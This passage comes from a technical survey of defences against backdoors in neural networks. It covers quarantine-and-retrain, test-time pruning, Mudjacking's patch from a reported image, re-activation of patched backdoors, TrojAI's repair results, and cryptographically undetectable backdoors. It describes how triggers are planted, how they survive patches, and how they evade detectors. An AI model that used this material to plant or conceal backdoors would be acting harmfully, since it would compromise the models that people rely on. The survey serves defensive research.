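### Quarantining the images that two models dispute

Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, get correct labels without asking anyone to label the flagged images:

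1. Retrain a copy of the suspect network on clean images in which random noise replaces 10% to 60% of the pixels. Use the largest training steps that keep clean accuracy within three percentage points of the original.
2. Run both networks on every incoming image. If they disagree, use the retrained network's answer and put the image in quarantine.
3. After 200 images are in quarantine, train a CycleGAN, a generative model that learns to turn one collection of images into another without matched pairs. Here it learns to turn clean images into quarantined ones, and so to add the trigger.
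4. Add the learned trigger to clean images whose labels are already known, and retrain both networks on them.

On a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, the noise alone reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 35%, and the learned trigger reduced it to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 94.2% with the noise and to 92.0% with the learned trigger. Across eight backdoored networks, the final ASR was below 4%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average. The eight included a network with a photo filter as the trigger and one whose backdoor needed two patches at once.

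In those tests, 20% of the incoming images were triggered. Veldanda and colleagues report that the sunglasses attack nearly disappears once the share of triggered images exceeds about 4%. A rough calculation shows why the share matters. The clean accuracies of the two face networks differ by 3.7 points, so they must disagree on at least 3.7% of clean images. If they disagree on 4% of clean images and 65% of triggered ones, triggered images make up 80% of the quarantine when 20% of inputs are triggered, 40% when 4% are, and only 14% when 1% are. At the two lower shares, the CycleGAN would learn mostly from clean images that are merely hard to classify.

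Veldanda and colleagues argue that this forces the attacker either to use the trigger rarely or to let the defence learn it. But an attacker trying to open a door lock needs to succeed only once, so this offers little protection there. The method also needs a fair number of clean images. With about two per person, a quarter of the usual number, the sunglasses trigger still worked 34% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 85.6%.

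The second network starts as a copy of the first, so the two agree wherever the noise leaves the backdoor intact. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) avoids this problem by auditing the classifier with an independent, general-purpose vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The defence keeps adapting to the incoming images and needs no labelled training data. If the vision-language model names the object correctly, it could also supply the missing label, but then the owner might not need the classifier.

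### Detecting and repairing from one batch

Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, use even less: 100 unlabelled images, ten of them triggered. For each image, their detector removes the neurons that the image activates strongly but that matter little to the batch as a whole, then classifies the batch again. If the image is triggered, this tends to disable the backdoor, which also changes the predictions for the other triggered images. The detector therefore treats an image as suspicious if removing its neurons changes many predictions.

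The repair keeps the six most suspicious images and estimates each neuron's Shapley value, which is the neuron's average effect when neurons are removed in many random orders. It then prunes neurons that matter a lot for the suspicious images but little for the whole batch. It uses the model's own answers as labels, because the aim is to stop the model from giving those answers on the suspicious images, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones.

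Guan and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing the images, namely TeCo, which compares kinds of image corruption, and random choice. These are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Images chosen by | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Their detector | 88.2% → 2.3% | 92.3% → 89.7% |
| ResNet | TeCo | 88.2% → 1.6% | 92.3% → 89.4% |
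| ResNet | Random choice | 88.2% → 65.2% | 92.3% → 83.7% |
| VGG | Their detector | 85.4% → 2.6% | 89.9% → 87.6% |
| VGG | TeCo | 85.4% → 65.6% | 89.9% → 87.5% |

TeCo's AUROC on the VGG networks was about 0.5, no better than chance, so the repair, which depends on TeCo's detection, also failed.

A randomly chosen set is about 10% triggered, close to the 15% in the base-rate example, so it gives the most direct evidence here of the effect of patching with mostly false alarms. Most of the backdoor survived, and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. But the results varied a lot between triggers. The ASR of a plain sticker dropped to 11%, while that of a blended image hardly changed.

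When only 1% of the images were triggered, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and used both detectors together. The average ASR fell to 5.7%, but clean accuracy dropped by 7.8 points, about three times the loss when 10% were triggered. They don't report how many triggered images got the right label after any of these repairs.

### Consistency checks that propose a label

Some inconsistencies do come with a suggested correction. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, have developers write short checks on a model's outputs. One check fires if a car briefly disappears from a video and then reappears. Another fires if the vehicle positions from the camera don't match those from the LIDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. A third fires if a heart-rhythm diagnosis switches to another and back within 30 seconds.

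The neighbouring frames show where the flickering car should be. If an object's label changes, the default correction is the label it has in most frames. Kang and colleagues retrained models on these "weak labels" and no new human labels. For vehicles in street video, 1,000 extra frames raised mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 34.4 to 49.9. On a self-driving dataset, where LIDAR supplied the corrections, it rose from 10.6 to 14.1. Accuracy at classifying heart rhythms rose from 70.7% to 72.1%.

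In samples of 50 alarms per check, 88% to 100% pointed to a real error in the model's output. This is far above the 15% in the base-rate example, partly because the models made many mistakes. If 30% of the outputs in that example were wrong, 89% of the check's alarms would be correct.

Kang and colleagues studied ordinary errors, and their default rule could make a backdoor worse. A car approaching the stop sign might classify it correctly in five distant frames, where the yellow square is too small to matter, and as "speed limit" in the next 20. The check would flag the change of label, but because "speed limit" is the most common label, the rule would relabel the five correct frames and teach the network the backdoor. If the square worked in every frame, the label wouldn't change and the check would flag nothing. A second sensor is safer in principle because a sticker is unlikely to fool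 both, but a laser scanner that locates vehicles can't read a road sign.

Kang and colleagues also used the checks to choose images for people to label. On the street video, this reached the same accuracy with 40% fewer labels than choosing images at random or by the model's uncertainty. For backdoors, this seems the better use of the checks, because the labels don't depend on the suspect model.

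### Mudjacking: repair from one reported image

*Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) starts from a single complaint. The paper considers a foundation model, a large network that turns any image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A provider runs the model as a cloud service, and clients train small classifiers on the feature vectors. If the model has a backdoor, it gives a triggered image a feature vector like those of the attacker's class, and every client's classifier inherits the fault.

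A client who finds a misclassified image $x_b$ sends it to the provider along with a reference image $x_r$, a correctly classified image from the same class. The provider needs the reference because the foundation model outputs feature vectors, not labels. The provider can therefore tell only that the two images should have similar feature vectors but don't.

The provider first looks for the trigger by covering one part of $x_b$ at a time and measuring how much closer the feature vector moves to that of $x_r$. If covering the yellow square raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.8, the square scores 0.7, while a letter gets a score near zero if covering it barely changes the similarity. A standard clustering method then splits the pixels into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and the high-scoring group becomes the estimated trigger $t$.

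The patch then turns the old model $h$ into a new one, $h'$, by minimising the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L_e = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x_b),\,h'(x_r)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_l = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x),\,h'(x)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_g = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(h'(x\oplus t),\,h'(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors that point the same way. $D$ contains unlabelled clean images and the reference, and $x\oplus t$ is image $x$ with the estimated trigger pasted on. The effectiveness loss $\mathcal L_e$ corrects the model's behaviour on the reported image, the locality loss $\mathcal L_l$ preserves its behaviour on clean images, and the generalizability loss $\mathcal L_g$ trains it to ignore the trigger on any image. The losses can have different weights in the sum, but they were weighted equally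 in the main tests.

In the main experiment, the provider trained the foundation model on CIFAR-10 and the client classified larger photographs in ten classes:

| Patch | ASR | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 76.5% | 0.1% |
| Mudjacking | 2.4% | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Without the effectiveness loss | 2.7% | 76.7% | 73.0% |
| Without the locality loss | 7.1% | 48.5% | 45.6% |
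| Without the generalizability loss | 26.5% | 76.7% | 50.6% |
| Fine-Pruning, adapted to this setting | 6.7% | 71.9% | 62.0% |
| Retraining only the client's classifier | 0.4% | 76.5% | 11.1% |

Without the effectiveness loss, the reported image stayed misclassified, but results on other triggered images barely changed. The complaint is therefore useful mainly because it contains the trigger. Retraining only the client's classifier gave the lowest ASR in the table, but it moved most triggered images from the attacker's label to another wrong label, because the feature vectors were still corrupted.

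Liu and colleagues tested five existing attacks, three on image models and two on language models, using eleven datasets. On image models, the ASR after patching was between 0.4% and 7.9%. One of the image models was OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and 50,000 images from a different collection were enough to patch it. On language models, the ASR after patching was still 17% to 24%, but those tests had only two classes, and a classifier without a backdoor would make about as many mistakes.

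They also designed 13 attacks to defeat the method, varying the trigger's shape, colours, size and position. Changing the pattern hardly helped the attacker. Placing the trigger at random helped more, leaving an ASR of 41%, but a variant of the patch that also pasted the estimated trigger at random places reduced this to 3.5%. Each trigger generally needs its own complaint. With two different triggers, one complaint left an ASR of 38%, and a second complaint, about the other trigger, reduced it to 2.3%.

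One of the 13 resembled the stop-sign attack because its backdoor was meant to work only on images from a single class. The patch reduced its ASR from 64% to 3.8%. But before the patch, the trigger also worked on 37% of images from other classes. The backdoor was therefore poorly confined to its intended class, so the test is weak evidence of how well the patch would work against one that is well confined.

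Mudjacking failed on a faint trigger spread over the whole image, reducing the attack success rate only from 83% to 60%. The same patch reduced the rate to 7.4% when given the exact trigger. Mudjacking's weak point is finding the trigger, as it is for other methods that rely on attribution maps.

### Who does the detecting?

Mudjacking needs no detector at the provider's end, but Liu and colleagues leave it to the client to notice wrong answers, by "automatic detection" or "manual analysis". The client must also know the image's true class to pick a reference. Mudjacking therefore moves detection to the client and requires more than a run-time check, which only has to flag an input as suspect.

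Patching reduces how often detection has to succeed. A detector that guards a model must catch every triggered image, but with patching, one detection can protect all of the provider's clients against that trigger. The first victims still suffer the attack, and each client may have to retrain its classifier after the patch.

Even a user who spots every error would mostly report ordinary ones, not the backdoor. On the same 10,000 images, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 90% attack success rate misclassifies 495 clean images and gives the attacker's label to 90 triggered ones, so again only 15% of the complaints concern the backdoor. At least all of these complaints are about real errors. Mudjacking treats each one as an attack, and in the only ordinary case that Liu and colleagues report, it fixed the image while lowering accuracy by 0.2 points. But three successive patches for the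 backdoor lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 74.9%. Liu and colleagues didn't test hundreds of patches in a row, or complaints from a malicious client who wants to damage the model.

### When the owner can clean the image

If the owner knows which region caused the error, they can remove it and compare the two versions of the image. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, patch a model from such pairs and report good results with only one. Their patch treats a layer's weights $W$ as a memory that turns each input, or key $k$, into an output $Wk$. It changes $W$ so that the triggered image's key $k^*$ produces the output that the cleaned image already gets:

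$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

$\Lambda$ is the correction the method solves for. The matrix $C$ records how strongly and how often the model uses each direction among its keys, so dividing by $C$ keeps the change away from directions that ordinary images use.

Suppose a key has one number for the octagon and one for the yellow square, and the weights for "speed limit" are (0, 5). A triggered stop sign has the key (1, 1) and scores 5, while a clean one has the key (1, 0) and scores 0. If $C$ has entries of 100 for the octagon and 1 for the square, the change to the weights must be a multiple of (0.01, 1). Choosing the multiple that gives the triggered sign a score of 0 makes the new weights about (−0.05, 0.05). The clean sign's score moves only from 0 to −0.05.

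Yang and colleagues show that the best layer to edit varies, and they choose it with a version of integrated gradients that runs from the triggered image to the cleaned one. They apply the same edit to models that rely on misleading cues nobody planted, including a model for skin lesions. Their argument that the edit spares other behaviour assumes that the model was trained on both clean and corrupted images, and that the statistics in $C$ cover both. A buyer who has never seen the training data may be unable to supply those statistics.

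Once the owner has the whole trigger, they can return to unlearning. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reconstructs the trigger for a pair of classes, then retrains the model on triggered images relabeled as the source class. It does the same for natural backdoors in models that nobody attacked.

### Is it a backdoor or just a feature?

Anyone patching a model has to decide which behaviour to remove. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the data can't determine this without further assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left every label correct. Networks trained on the modified collection tended to label other things as cats when a hat was added.

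Two identical collections of photographs could have different origins. An attacker may have added the hats in one, while the photographers of the other simply liked cats in hats. Training on either collection gives the same network, so a detector that examines only the data and the network must give the same result for both, and will be wrong about one of them.

Attackers may not need to plant a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes a network label them "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues more broadly that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

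Every defence therefore relies on an assumption that can fail. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Methods that look for unusual activations rely on triggered images producing different activations from clean ones, but an attacker can train the network to remove that difference. Other methods rely on poisoned images not helping the network classify clean ones, but a correctly labelled image of a cat in a hat might help.

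Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score for the training label on images with feature $\phi$, when the network trains on exactly $k$ other images with that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the gain from one more example. The case for this assumption is that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

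They tested this in eight settings on CIFAR-10. In seven, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean training images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The AUROC was only 0.61 in the eighth, where so many images were poisoned that one more made no difference, but training on smaller samples raised it to 0.99. Removing the most suspicious images and retraining restored accuracy on triggered images to 83–85% in all eight settings. However, each setting required training 100,000 networks, and the method needs the training data, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

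A coarse signal from outside the data and the model can supply part of the missing information. Suppose a person reports that the model labeled a horse in a hat as a cat. The answer is wrong and the owner wants it fixed, whether an attacker or a photographer put hats on the cats in the training images. For repair, knowing that the answer is wrong is more useful than knowing who caused the fault.

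Comparing two models brings in outside knowledge of the right answer only if the models learned from different evidence. Two networks trained on the same cats in hats would probably both answer "cat", so the comparison would not flag the input. Checks that disturb the image rely on an assumption about how triggers behave and bring in no outside knowledge of the right answer.

Even a reliable complaint doesn't specify how broadly to correct the model. "Ignore hats", "ignore this hat" and "ignore hats on horses" would all fix the error on the reported image. Liu and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the offending pixels should never affect the features of any image. That assumption is sensible for a yellow square, but not for football pitches, which help a network recognise schools in aerial images.

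## Whether a patched model still holds the backdoor

Mudjacking and most other patches count as successful when the attack success rate (ASR) drops to a few per cent. The test covers only the known trigger, so a low ASR is evidence that this trigger no longer works, but not that similar triggers fail or that the mechanism behind the backdoor is gone from the weights.

Suppose one neuron in the stop-sign network responds to yellow squares. The attacker's sticker gives it an activation of 3, and its weight for "speed limit" is 4, so the sticker adds 12 to that score. The octagon and the lettering give "stop" a score of 10, so the network classifies the sign as "speed limit". A patch then lowers the weight to 3. The sticker now adds only 9, so the network classifies the sign correctly and the attack success rate (ASR) is zero. But a slightly larger sticker that raises the activation to 3.5 adds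 10.5, and the backdoor works again.

A stronger patch might lower the weight to 0. Yellow squares would then no longer trigger the backdoor, but the neuron that detects them would still be in the network, and later training could reconnect it to the model's answer. An owner who plans to retrain the model for new signs, or to pass it on to customers who will, has more reason to care about this than one who never changes it again.

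Adversarial patterns can fool even a network that never had a backdoor, so a realistic standard for a patched network is that variations on the trigger fool it no more often than they fool a clean network.

### How quickly the backdoor returns

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether patched networks still held part of the backdoor mechanism by training them a little further on a small set of images, a few of which contained the trigger. That was too few to teach the backdoor to a network that had lost it, but a network that had kept most of the mechanism would need only a little training to recover it.

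They used two controls. One was a network that never had a backdoor. The other was an "exact" patch, which retrains the network on images that carry the attacker's real trigger and their correct labels. These are averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ASR before further training | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact patch | 1.3% | 2.2% |
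| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| i-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

FST is a fine-tuning patch that resets the network's final layer, and PAM is Min and colleagues' own patch. The usual test, which measures attack success rate (ASR), does not distinguish a network patched with FST from one that never had a backdoor, because the ASR was equally low in both. Yet a little training brought the patched network's ASR back to 94%.

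The backdoor did not always return so strongly. On a larger network, a sticker trigger recovered to only 18% after i-BAU, although a blended trigger recovered to 98%. The experiment also doesn't show whether later training on clean images alone would restore the backdoor. The danger is real only if triggered images get into the later training data or an attacker has access to the weights. Min and colleagues point out that users often fine-tune patched models for new tasks, which gives an attacker a second chance to poison the data.

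To find out why the exact patch held up better, they mixed the weights of each patched network, $W_1$, with those of the original backdoored one, $W_0$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

The mixture is the backdoored network at $t=0$ and the patched network at $t=1$. With the ordinary patches, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up a little more than half of the mixture. With the exact patch, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%. Ordinary patching apparently stops as soon as the trigger fails, when the weights are still fairly close to those of the backdoored network.

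PAM tries to push the weights farther away. It looks for weights $W$ that minimise

$$L\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. The number $\rho$ sets how far back towards the backdoored network PAM steps before it measures the loss. More of the backdoor still works at that point, so the training has something left to correct even when the trigger already fails on the current network.

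Min and colleagues report a drop of around two points in clean accuracy. That matches the CIFAR-10 results, but on Tiny ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the average attack success rate after further training was 7.5%. On CIFAR-10 they also used different values of $\rho$ for different triggers, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger could not do. They suggest raising $\rho$ as far as clean accuracy allows, and report that the results change little once $\rho$ is above 0.3.

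PAM and the exact patch may do well for another reason. Both train the network to give correct labels to images that carry a real or reconstructed trigger. This training may remove the backdoor mechanism, or it may add a second mechanism that cancels it. In the earlier example, a new neuron that subtracted 12 from "speed limit" whenever a yellow square appeared would also give an ASR of zero and might also resist a little retraining, so the experiment can't distinguish cancellation from removal.

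### How much of the old activity remains

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined the activations directly. In each layer of the backdoored network, they picked out the neurons most closely tied to the trigger. They then ran triggered images through the backdoored network (A), the patched one (D) and a clean one (C), and measured how similar the activations of those neurons were. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" averages the result over the $N$ layers:

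$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

$S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the patched and backdoored networks in layer $l$, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The formula gives the backdoored network a score of 1 and the clean network a score of 0. If the backdoored network's similarity in some layer is 1 with itself, 0.3 with the clean network and 0.8 with the patched one, the patched network's score for that layer is $0.5/0.7$, or about 0.71.

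The coefficient stayed high in many patched networks whose ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and i-BAU, and notably high after FST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that FST mainly disrupts activations by resetting layers. This resembles the example in which the patch sets one weight to 0 and leaves the neuron unchanged, and it agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that the backdoor came back quickly after FST.

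The two studies agree less about i-BAU, which had one of the lower coefficients but the highest ASR after further training. They used different attacks and different shares of poisoned images, so their results may not actually conflict. Still, the difference suggests that neither measure is yet a reliable way to tell how much of a backdoor remains in a network. Similar activations can also be harmless if later layers don't use them.

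Zhu and colleagues then tried slightly altered versions of each trigger. After patching with i-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU or FST, the original triggers had an average ASR of 2% to 7% on CIFAR-10. Altered triggers designed with full access to the patched network reached 85% to 96%. Those designed by an attacker who could only send images and read the network's scores reached 43% to 75%.

These figures look devastating, but the same approach also worked on clean networks:

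| Altered triggers, CIFAR-10 | Four patched networks, average | Clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with full access | 92% | 85% |
| Attacker who can only send images | 58% | 57% |

Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects image classifiers' ordinary vulnerability to adversarial patterns. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the success rate with full access was 71% for patched networks and 40% for clean ones. However, the 71% average includes two patches that had often left the original trigger working on CIFAR-10.

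Min and colleagues ran a similar test in which they used a network with the exact patch as a stand-in for a clean one and discouraged alterations that fooled it. The altered triggers raised the ASR by 66 points on average on networks with ordinary patches but had little effect on clean networks, which is better evidence that something specific to the backdoor survives patching. When they prepared the alterations for one patch and tried them on networks with other patches, the ASR averaged 32%, so an attacker who doesn't know which patch the owner used is at some disadvantage.

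The owner could try to disrupt altered triggers by adding random noise to every incoming image. At the highest noise level Zhu and colleagues tested, an altered blended trigger still worked 57–75% of the time, while clean accuracy fell to 67–70%. They acknowledge that their attacks would be difficult against a patch that lowered both the coefficient and the ASR, but say that optimising the coefficient directly is not feasible. Computing it requires triggered images and a clean network for comparison, which an owner seldom has.

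### TrojAI turns to repair

IARPA's *TrojAI* describes the programme's original goal as detecting backdoors in finished AI systems before anyone used them. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 and added repair. Discarding every suspicious model seemed increasingly impractical as models became more expensive, and false alarms would mean discarding clean models too. Reese and colleagues also attribute the change to theoretical work suggesting that repair might avoid some of the difficulties of detection.

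The programme held a repair round for image classifiers in June 2024. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, provided 288 classifiers for practice, a known share of which had backdoors (*Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, 2025). In a repair round, the evaluators give the teams models, sometimes with a few images, without revealing which models have backdoors. The teams return repaired models and may add steps that run on each incoming image. The evaluators then test the result on withheld clean and triggered images.

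The main score is called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a patch cuts the ASR from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is $0.9 \times 0.947$, or about 0.85. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so only accuracy counts. A loss of accuracy lowers fidelity more than it lowers the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). A patch that removed the backdoor completely but halved accuracy from 95% would have a fidelity of 0.5 and a DER of about 0.71. Both scores use the attacker's known trigger, so high fidelity is not evidence that altered triggers fail or that the backdoor mechanism is gone.

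Reese and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Sample rejection refuses suspicious images. In the June round, for example, a team from Boston University switched off random units and checked how much the model's confidence changed. The team also tried input purification, blurring each image or filtering out its fine detail on the assumption that triggers are mostly sharp patterns. An attacker can evade this by hiding the trigger in the image's coarse, gradual variations, as some published attacks do.

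The programme calls patching "model correction". One method, SEAM, retrains the model on clean images with random labels so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task using a small set of correct labels. Another, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the rest. FST also resets the final layer, and its results are a reason not to judge ETF-FT by a low attack success rate (ASR) alone. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the suspect one. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, called distillation a pretty reliable way "to remove some of the triggers".

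The final report gives June 2024 scores for three methods:

| Method | ASR, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of activation correction as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another, but the other columns fit 0.94. The scores are also consistent with an average over equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. If so, leaving every model untouched would score 0.50, because it scores 0 on a backdoored model and 1 on a clean one. Pruning scored barely higher, because it disabled most of the triggers but badly damaged clean models.

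Rejection and activation correction both come from SRI International, one of the programme's research teams. A separate network compares the activations for each new image with those for 300 clean reference images. It either rejects the image or corrects the activations so that the model gives the right answer. The best score in the table therefore comes from a method that requires extra computation for every image and doesn't change the weights, unlike a patch, which the owner applies once.

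The method also depends on having a collection of clean and backdoored models for training. SRI trained the comparison network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images for each. In a separate test on that collection, the ASR was 18% with suitable reference images and 29% with images from a different domain. An owner with an unusual model and no collection of similar backdoored models would probably get worse results.

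The table contains no purification method and only one simple patch, so it can't show which family is best. Repair looked no easier in the programme's October 2024 round, which used language models. The best fidelity on a leaderboard for that round was 0.52.

### Certified mitigation and the programme's verdict

All these methods rely on rules of thumb about how backdoors behave, and Reese and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to them. A certified defence would come with a proof that no trigger within a stated limit can change the model's answer. One approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise during training to make the model less sensitive to small changes. However, a large sticker or a warp may exceed the limit, and a buyer of a finished model may not be able to repeat the training.

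A patched model could be certified even if the backdoor mechanism remained. If the proof covers every version of the yellow square that an attacker could use, it matters less that some neuron still responds to yellow squares. But the guarantee might no longer hold if somebody retrained the model, and the leftover neuron would then matter again.

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. Defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean" after any of the repairs the programme explored. They recommend combining rejection and patching: a lightweight filter catches suspicious images, and the owner later uses those images to develop a patch. On this view, patching makes defenders less reliant on detection but does not replace it.

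### What would show that a backdoor is gone?

An owner who has the real trigger can measure its attack success rate (ASR), try variations on it, and check whether the backdoor returns unusually quickly in a copy of the patched model. Running the same tests on a clean network of the same design would show how much of the effect occurs without a backdoor. If the patched model behaved like the clean one in every test, that would be good evidence that this backdoor is gone, but little evidence about any others in the model.

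Most owners don't have the trigger. They could plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model, as Wu and Wang suggest for choosing a patch's settings, and run all of these tests on the copy. The results are useful only if the attacker's backdoor is similar.

Alternatively, they could search the patched model for a trigger, but Min and colleagues' results are discouraging. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, yet the real backdoor returned to 92%, compared with 2% after training on the real trigger. The reconstruction evidently missed part of what the network had learned, so a test that relied on the same reconstruction could miss it too.

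A weakened backdoor may also be harder for model-level detectors to find. TrojAI's analysts tested this on language models whose backdoors were unreliable from the start. On question-answering models, the median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. In a later round, four detectors that had separated backdoored from clean models perfectly performed less consistently on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. If patched image classifiers behave the same way, a patch could hide a backdoor from the detector without removing it.

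Checking whether an arbitrary patch has removed a backdoor, without knowing the trigger, is in general as hard as detecting backdoors in the first place. A test that could always do this correctly would also work on networks that nobody had patched, unless it relied on some trace of the patching itself. It would therefore be a perfect model-level backdoor detector.

This check would happen once, before the model went into use, so the owner still wouldn't have to judge every incoming image. But an owner who chose patching because detection had failed would need detection again to find out whether the patch had worked. If the owner could prove that the patching procedure gives right answers whatever backdoor the model had, nobody would need to inspect the patched model.

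## What theory says about repair without detection

Theorists have identified some cases in which a repair can be proved to work and some in which it cannot. The question is important because some backdoors cannot be found by any inspection of the model.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The paper gives two ways for the firm to hide a backdoor so that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. The proofs assume that certain problems used in cryptography cannot be solved in polynomial time.

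One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, nobody else can forge a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check one. The firm builds this check into the classifier, treating one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and returns the firm's label.

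In a photograph of a stop sign, the signature could be hidden in the last binary digit of some pixel values, where nobody would see it. An ordinary photograph has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so testing accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor. Each photograph needs its own signature, so a trigger search has no common pattern to recover. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single image on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with access to the weights.

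An owner who reads the weights might still notice the checking procedure. The other construction hides the tampering even from that owner, but only for networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The firm runs exactly the training algorithm the customer asked for, on the customer's data, and tampers only with the random numbers, giving them a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding a small pattern in that direction to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the label. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie newer encryption methods.

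Modern image classifiers train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this second backdoor would survive such training. Its secret pattern is also the same for every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the pattern can trigger the backdoor too.

The signature backdoor can also resist patching. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent never changes its weights. The method uses a form of error correction. For example, if a network holds three copies of a value and uses the median, changing one copy alone doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for each copy is zero. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the backdoor in place, because it doesn't change the network's weights, just as it doesn't change idle neurons. The owner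 would probably notice that nothing had changed.

These results rule out a model-level detector that catches every backdoor, but they don't make TrojAI's detectors useless against cruder attacks. They also don't rule out input-level detection, because a triggered image contains information that the model alone does not. For instance, an owner who found the public key in the weights could check every incoming photograph for a valid signature.

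### A game of spotting the trigger

Input-level detection is the subject of Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which came out of ARC, the group that proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. They study functions that give every input one of two labels, and define a game for any class of such functions:

1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from the class and decides how likely each input is.
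2. Chance selects the trigger $x^*$, drawn in the same way as any ordinary input.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give $x^*$ the other label and may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. After a coin toss, the defender receives either $f$ with a random ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

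The defender sees a full description of the function. The class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing the trigger, the defender might have no chance. Suppose every function in the class labels a single input 1 and all others 0. The attacker could choose an $f$ that labels $x^*$ 1 and an $f^*$ that labels some other random input 1. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would see a function that labels one random input 1, along with a second, unrelated input, and so couldn't tell the two cases apart.

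How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each function in a class labels an image 1 if its brightness exceeds some threshold, and otherwise 0. These functions can give a single image either label, but none can label a dark image 1 and a brighter one 0, so the class has VC dimension 1.

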